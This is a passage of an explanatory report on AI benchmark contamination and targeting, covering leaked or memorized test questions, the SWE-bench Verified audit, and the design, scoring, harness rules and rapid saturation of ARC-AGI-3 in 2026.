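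Version 5 followed on 28 October and raised the share to 60 percent. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 46. Moonshot had said it would release Kimi's weights but had not yet done so. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, had 32.

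IT之家 concludes that private questions removed the points open models had gained by optimizing for public ones. But version 5 also replaced or revised several tests and gave more weight to long practical tasks. In FrontierCode 2.0, for example, a model must make changes to real software that the project's maintainers would accept, and a single serious fault reduces the task's score to zero. Open models may have fallen behind because they are worse at such work.

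The individual tests don't fit the explanation well either. The widest gaps were on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, and on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* marks HLE-Diamond as not private. Terminal-Bench-Science seems to be public too, because five other tests already make up the 60 percent. Kimi scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68. HLE-Diamond counts for a tenth of the index, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between the two models.

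FrontierCode, by contrast, is apparently one of the private tests, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7. If private questions were the main cause of the wider gap, the open models should do worst on the private tests. But the public tests may still have been unfamiliar. Terminal-Bench-Science is at version 0.1, so laboratories have had little time to practise for it.

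A cleaner experiment would split one benchmark at random into public and private halves and leave everything else unchanged. A model tuned to the public questions would score lower on the private half than on the public one.

### Faulty tests and familiar problems in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from software projects and runs tests on the code they write. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 and used it to track its own models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

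The company's audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed. According to The Decoder, the audit found that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which can raise scores.

The two faults can also interact. Suppose a test accepts only a function with a particular name that the problem never mentions. A good programmer would usually fail, while a model that has memorized the original repair might pass. The 59.4 percent is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so when scores are already high, a further gain may reflect memorized repairs more than better programming.

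Changing to a new benchmark helped only temporarily. When OpenAI described a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, it reported that the best models' pass rate on the public part had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. That rise is about as steep as the one on ARC-AGI-2, and the score alone can't show how much of it came from better programming.

### How secret questions get out

To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies' servers. They believed that the companies would not normally train on such data, but as a precaution they held back a few finished problems from everyone. If a model later scores higher on the problems it was sent than on those held back, the problems it was sent have probably leaked. But a small reserve can reveal only a large leak, because with 50 problems a score near 80 percent has a standard error of almost 6 points.

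Open-weight models carry less of this risk because evaluators can run them on their own machines. A private test may therefore stay secret from developers of open models while becoming less secret from companies with closed ones. Any advantage from leaks would go to the closed models, which also lead the Artificial Analysis index. This isn't evidence that any company has used questions from a private test.

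Hiding only the answers offers less protection than hiding the questions. A developer who has the questions can pay experts to solve them, or have a model attempt each one many times and use its most common answer. The 60 percent in the Artificial Analysis index includes tests where only the answers are private.

A company can also get access to a benchmark's secret questions by paying for the benchmark. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's mathematics test, FrontierMath, and could see problems from it. OpenAI's o3-preview set a record on that test. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders could no longer rely on secrecy to rule it out.

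A company that can see a benchmark's problems learns which topics and methods to practise, and can choose the version of its model that does best, even if it never trains on the problems themselves. Testing the model on problems the company has never seen would reveal memorized answers. It would reveal practice on the same topics only if the unseen problems also differed in kind, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 intended for their private sets.

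## ARC-AGI-3: a benchmark designed to resist targeting

When the ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, it already believed that practice on similar puzzles had inflated scores on ARC-AGI-2. The new benchmark, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games, which the Foundation calls environments. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal.

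In the games *ARC-AGI-3* describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. They have at most seven inputs: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

A game might have a blue square, a hollow frame and a grey block. The first key the player presses moves the square up, so the square is probably the player's piece. The first level ends when the square enters the frame. On the second level, a wall surrounds the frame and opens when the square bumps into the grey block. On the third, the wall closes again after ten moves, so the player has to plan a route. Nobody explains these rules, and each level builds on the ones before.

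The real games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of everyday objects or conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. When the Foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that every person can solve every game. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

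### How the score counts actions

A player who tries everything will eventually win some games without understanding them. The Foundation therefore scores a model by comparing the number of actions it needs (a) with the number a first-time human player needed (h). The value of h is the median among people who completed the level, for example the third best of five. A model's reasoning doesn't count as an action.

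```
Level score   S = (h / a)², at most 1.15;  0 if the level is not completed
Game score    E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15   for five levels
Total score   T = average of E over all games
```

If the person needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the level score is (10/100)², or 1 percent. A model that completes the first three of five levels as efficiently as the person gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent, for the game. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it gets 10 percent. Another rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, so using fewer actions than the person on those three levels can't raise the score above 40 percent. The printed formula squares the cap of 1.15 along with the ratio, which would allow a level score of 132 percent, but the text gives the maximum as 115 percent.

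The example with 100 actions is hypothetical, because the Foundation stops a model after it takes five times the human median number of actions for a level. A model that finishes just within that limit scores about 4 percent, and one that needs more actions scores zero.

The scoring has already changed once. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human baseline at launch came from the second-best of the ten players, and a model got no extra credit for beating it. Under those rules, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25 percent. In the paper's April revision, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50 percent.

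A total score of 100 percent is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

### Public games that reveal little about the private ones

The public tasks in ARC-AGI-2 closely resembled the hidden ones, which made them good templates for practice material. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and the other 55 for the yearly competition. The public games are easier and use only some of the mechanics in the private ones. If the design works, practice material based on the public games will miss much of what the test contains, however many variations a laboratory makes.

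The designers also tried to make the games different from one another and from existing video games. They asked whether a single program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. This test is a practical version of Chollet's idea that program length can measure how much two tasks share.

One competitor's experience suggests that the hidden games do differ from the public ones. In its account of the 2026 contest's first prizes, ARC Prize says the third-placed entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the hidden score.

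The public games are easier than the private ones, so every model should do better on them, whether or not it has seen them. A gap between public and private scores is therefore no longer a clear sign of memorization. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 4.9 percent on the public games and 1.4 percent on the semi-private ones, and attributes the gap to the difference in difficulty. Some of the gap could also come from memorization, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much.

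### Rules against special preparation

The Foundation planned an official leaderboard without harnesses. Every model would get no tools and the same short prompt, which states that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The Foundation compares this to a person walking into its testing centre knowing nothing about the games. Developers who build special software can report their own scores on a separate community leaderboard. The Foundation doesn't verify these scores and warns against reading them as progress towards general intelligence.

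A ban on harnesses does not restrict training. The Foundation promises to discount gains from targeting, including gains from training on lookalike games, but the paper gives no method for detecting such training or estimating how many points it adds. The only other protection against lookalike games is that the private games' mechanics differ from the public ones.

An experiment before the launch supported the ban. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then ran the harnesses on all 25. One harness, from Duke University, lets a model write Python code to search its record of earlier frames and actions. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without this harness and 97.1 percent with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0 percent with or without the harness.

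The Foundation concludes that a model can read the grids and operate the controls, since it plays well once it has the right strategy. It also concludes that engineered harnesses are a poor measure of general progress, because success on games their builders have seen does not carry over to other games.

The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. TR87 is not one of the three games that the researchers worked with, although The Decoder describes it as a known environment. If the researchers had never seen it or anything close to it, the harness helped greatly with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another. It would still be unreliable, but for a different reason. The paper doesn't list the results for the remaining games, so its claim of an "extreme" split rests on two examples.

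Systems built for the benchmark had an early lead over general models. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. No commercial model had reached that score on the official leaderboard by early July 2026, though the games and conditions differed.

### Two settings that tripled a score

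In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games. The company found this odd, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten several commercial video games, including Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. When OpenAI's researchers examined its attempts, they found two problems in the Foundation's software.

First, the software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, the software deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold only about 40 frames.

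OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction instead of deletion, replacing the older part of a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The weights were the same in both runs, so this gain did not come from training. It also differs from the gain that a harness written for particular games can give, because neither setting contains information about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Its researchers did look for the problem in the benchmark's own logs, but choosing two standard settings leaves little room for tuning a system to the test. The company trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible to them, so the Foundation's software had put GPT-5.6 in an unfamiliar situation.

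Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings if the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He granted that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but thought this tolerable as long as the settings and costs are clear.

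ARC Prize's official *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from two kinds of harness. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. So the original ban on harnesses now covers only those made for the benchmark.

### From half a percent to saturation

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. For the last three models, the Standard scores come from Faisal and the adapter scores come from ARC Prize's dated list. The list doesn't name the harness, but its scores for two of these models match the adapter scores Faisal gives.

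| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

Scores hardly moved at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached about 1.5 percent. In July, Alberto extended the line on the chart in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and guessed that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. With the adapter, they did so in September.

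Both the model and the software changed between GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent and Astra's 99.9 percent. On the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent between July and September, so most of the rise remains when the software stays roughly the same. The earliest scores are less comparable because the Foundation changed its prompt in the spring or early summer.

Astra's score depended heavily on memory. On the Standard harness, it ranged from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With the adapter, it was between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting, including "none". More reasoning per turn helped when the model had to reconstruct its plans from notes, but once it could keep them, its score had almost no room to improve. On the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high at "none" as at low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

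Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which was designed to resist targeting, therefore rose at least as fast as those on ARC-AGI-2, where commercial models took ten months to go from 3 to 85 percent. A fast rise alone is poor evidence of targeting if it also occurs on a benchmark designed to prevent it. But if laboratories had practised for both tests, that could also explain why both sets of scores rose so quickly.

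### Practice on similar games

The games suit the verified fine-tuning loop in one respect. Each game's program detects when the player has completed a level, so no separate verifier is needed. A win also proves that the game is solvable, so nobody has to supply a solution first.

Practice on games, however, is much more expensive than practice on grids. Astra's run at maximum effort on the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. Its best run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. At $342 each, 100,000 attempts would cost about $34 million, while the same number of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $2 each would cost $200,000. The cost wouldn't stop a large laboratory, which doesn't pay list price for its own models and could use simpler games and cheaper models. But it makes a laboratory less likely to cover the possible games as densely as it could cover grid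 puzzles.

A lack of ideas for new games may limit targeting more than a lack of money does. The Foundation's studio found that thinking of a game was often harder than programming it. Current models may be inventive enough to come up with many of the private games' mechanics, but outsiders can't tell how many while those games stay secret.

Opus 5 prompted the most specific dispute about such practice. It scored 30.2 percent, up from a record of 7.8 percent two weeks earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. Anthropic had not explained the gain. It developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, but this doesn't show that it did.

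The argument that Opus 5's gains are narrower than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests is based on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from this genre of games.

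It is striking when a player states the rules before the first move, because it has had no chance to test them. In the invented game with the grey block, a model that has practised on a thousand games with switches might guess at once that the block opens the wall. The guess would be right, but it would have little to do with exploring this game. A person who has played many video games might make the same guess, though, and a model could also have learned about switches and doors from ordinary training text.

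Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, answered that a conventional puzzle may not test novelty at all and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but said they were much smaller. They still disagree about the size of the gains, and one private collection provides too few results to settle the question. Kamradt and Ning each have a stake in the reputation of their own benchmark.

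The companies haven't said whether their models trained on lookalike games, so the question remains open. OpenAI's article on the two settings doesn't discuss it. ARC Prize's report on Astra, which Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop reviewed, doesn't raise the possibility either, and doesn't lower the score to account for it. ARC Prize's list gives results for Google's Gemini 4 models but doesn't describe how they were trained.

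### What efficient play can show

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The Foundation found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The Foundation had expected action counts to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

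These figures rule out blind search but not practice. The score counts only actions from the first move of a game onward, not anything the model did in training. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for that earlier practice, but the ARC-AGI-3 formula can't, because the Foundation doesn't know what a company's model has practised. Better exploration and better prior guesses both lower the number of actions.

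Astra's notes during play are somewhat more informative. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. One note maps operations such as "rotate" to the coordinates of the controls that perform them, and another lists a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. A model that had recognized the game would have less need to build a description piece by piece. But practice on other games could have taught Astra to take notes this way.

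If a model learns from lookalike games to try each control, write down what changes and test a guess before relying on it, it has learned a general method that would be useful well beyond the benchmark, and its higher score partly reflects that. If it learns that grey blocks are usually switches, the gain should disappear in games where they are not. Ning expects the general method to grow out of this narrower learning as researchers add stranger cases. He compares it to programming, where models first mastered small exercises such as HumanEval and later became useful as coding agents.

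A high score on ARC-AGI-2 did not reliably mean a high score on ARC-AGI-3's games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Heavy practice on grid puzzles could explain these gaps, but so could difficulty with long games, and GPT-5.6's score of 7.8 percent had turned out to depend heavily on how the software handled the model's memory.

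The whole rise is hard to explain by practice alone. Within ten weeks, models from three companies scored above 97 percent on games designed to be unlike the public ones. To achieve this through practice, each company would have needed practice games with very similar mechanics, or a leak of the semi-private games, for which there is no evidence. Models that had become better at keeping track of a long task and revising their guesses would do well without either. Practice may still have added a good deal, particularly for Opus 5. The result is strong evidence of general progress only if laboratories had not prepared for this test too.

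### The offline competition

After the results of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, there is less need to assume a leak. The competition's games come from the fully private set, and the systems run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. According to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 4,923 teams took part, and Yi-Chia Chen came second, 1.40 points behind. An NVIDIA team, NVARC3, finished another 11.86 points behind Chen. The $700,000 Grand Prize remained unclaimed.

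The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent on the Standard harness. The two scores come from different sets of games, and an entry built for the contest counts as specially prepared under the Foundation's standard. Even so, a score near 70 percent evidently doesn't require a frontier laboratory's training data.

Tufa Labs had also won the contest's first milestone prize in June, with an entry based on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. The entry treated each game as a programming problem: the model inspected the grid through Python, ran code, took an action and looked at the result. The team found that it performed worse with hand-crafted tools, but improved with better base models and image input. The final entry may have worked differently, but the June result suggests that a simple, general setup can gain more from a stronger model than from engineering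 aimed at the games. The result doesn't show what Qwen had been trained on.

### The Foundation's verdict and its next benchmark

At the launch, when every model scored below 1 percent, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The Foundation has kept to that position, calling Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it says that it is not claiming that the model is AGI. It had said from the start that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the Foundation points out that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

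Faisal reports that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Such tasks could be harder to practise for, because the verified fine-tuning loop needs an automatic check, which is difficult to write for an idea that nobody has had yet. But the Foundation will also need a way to check answers, and a laboratory that learns how the check works could train against it.
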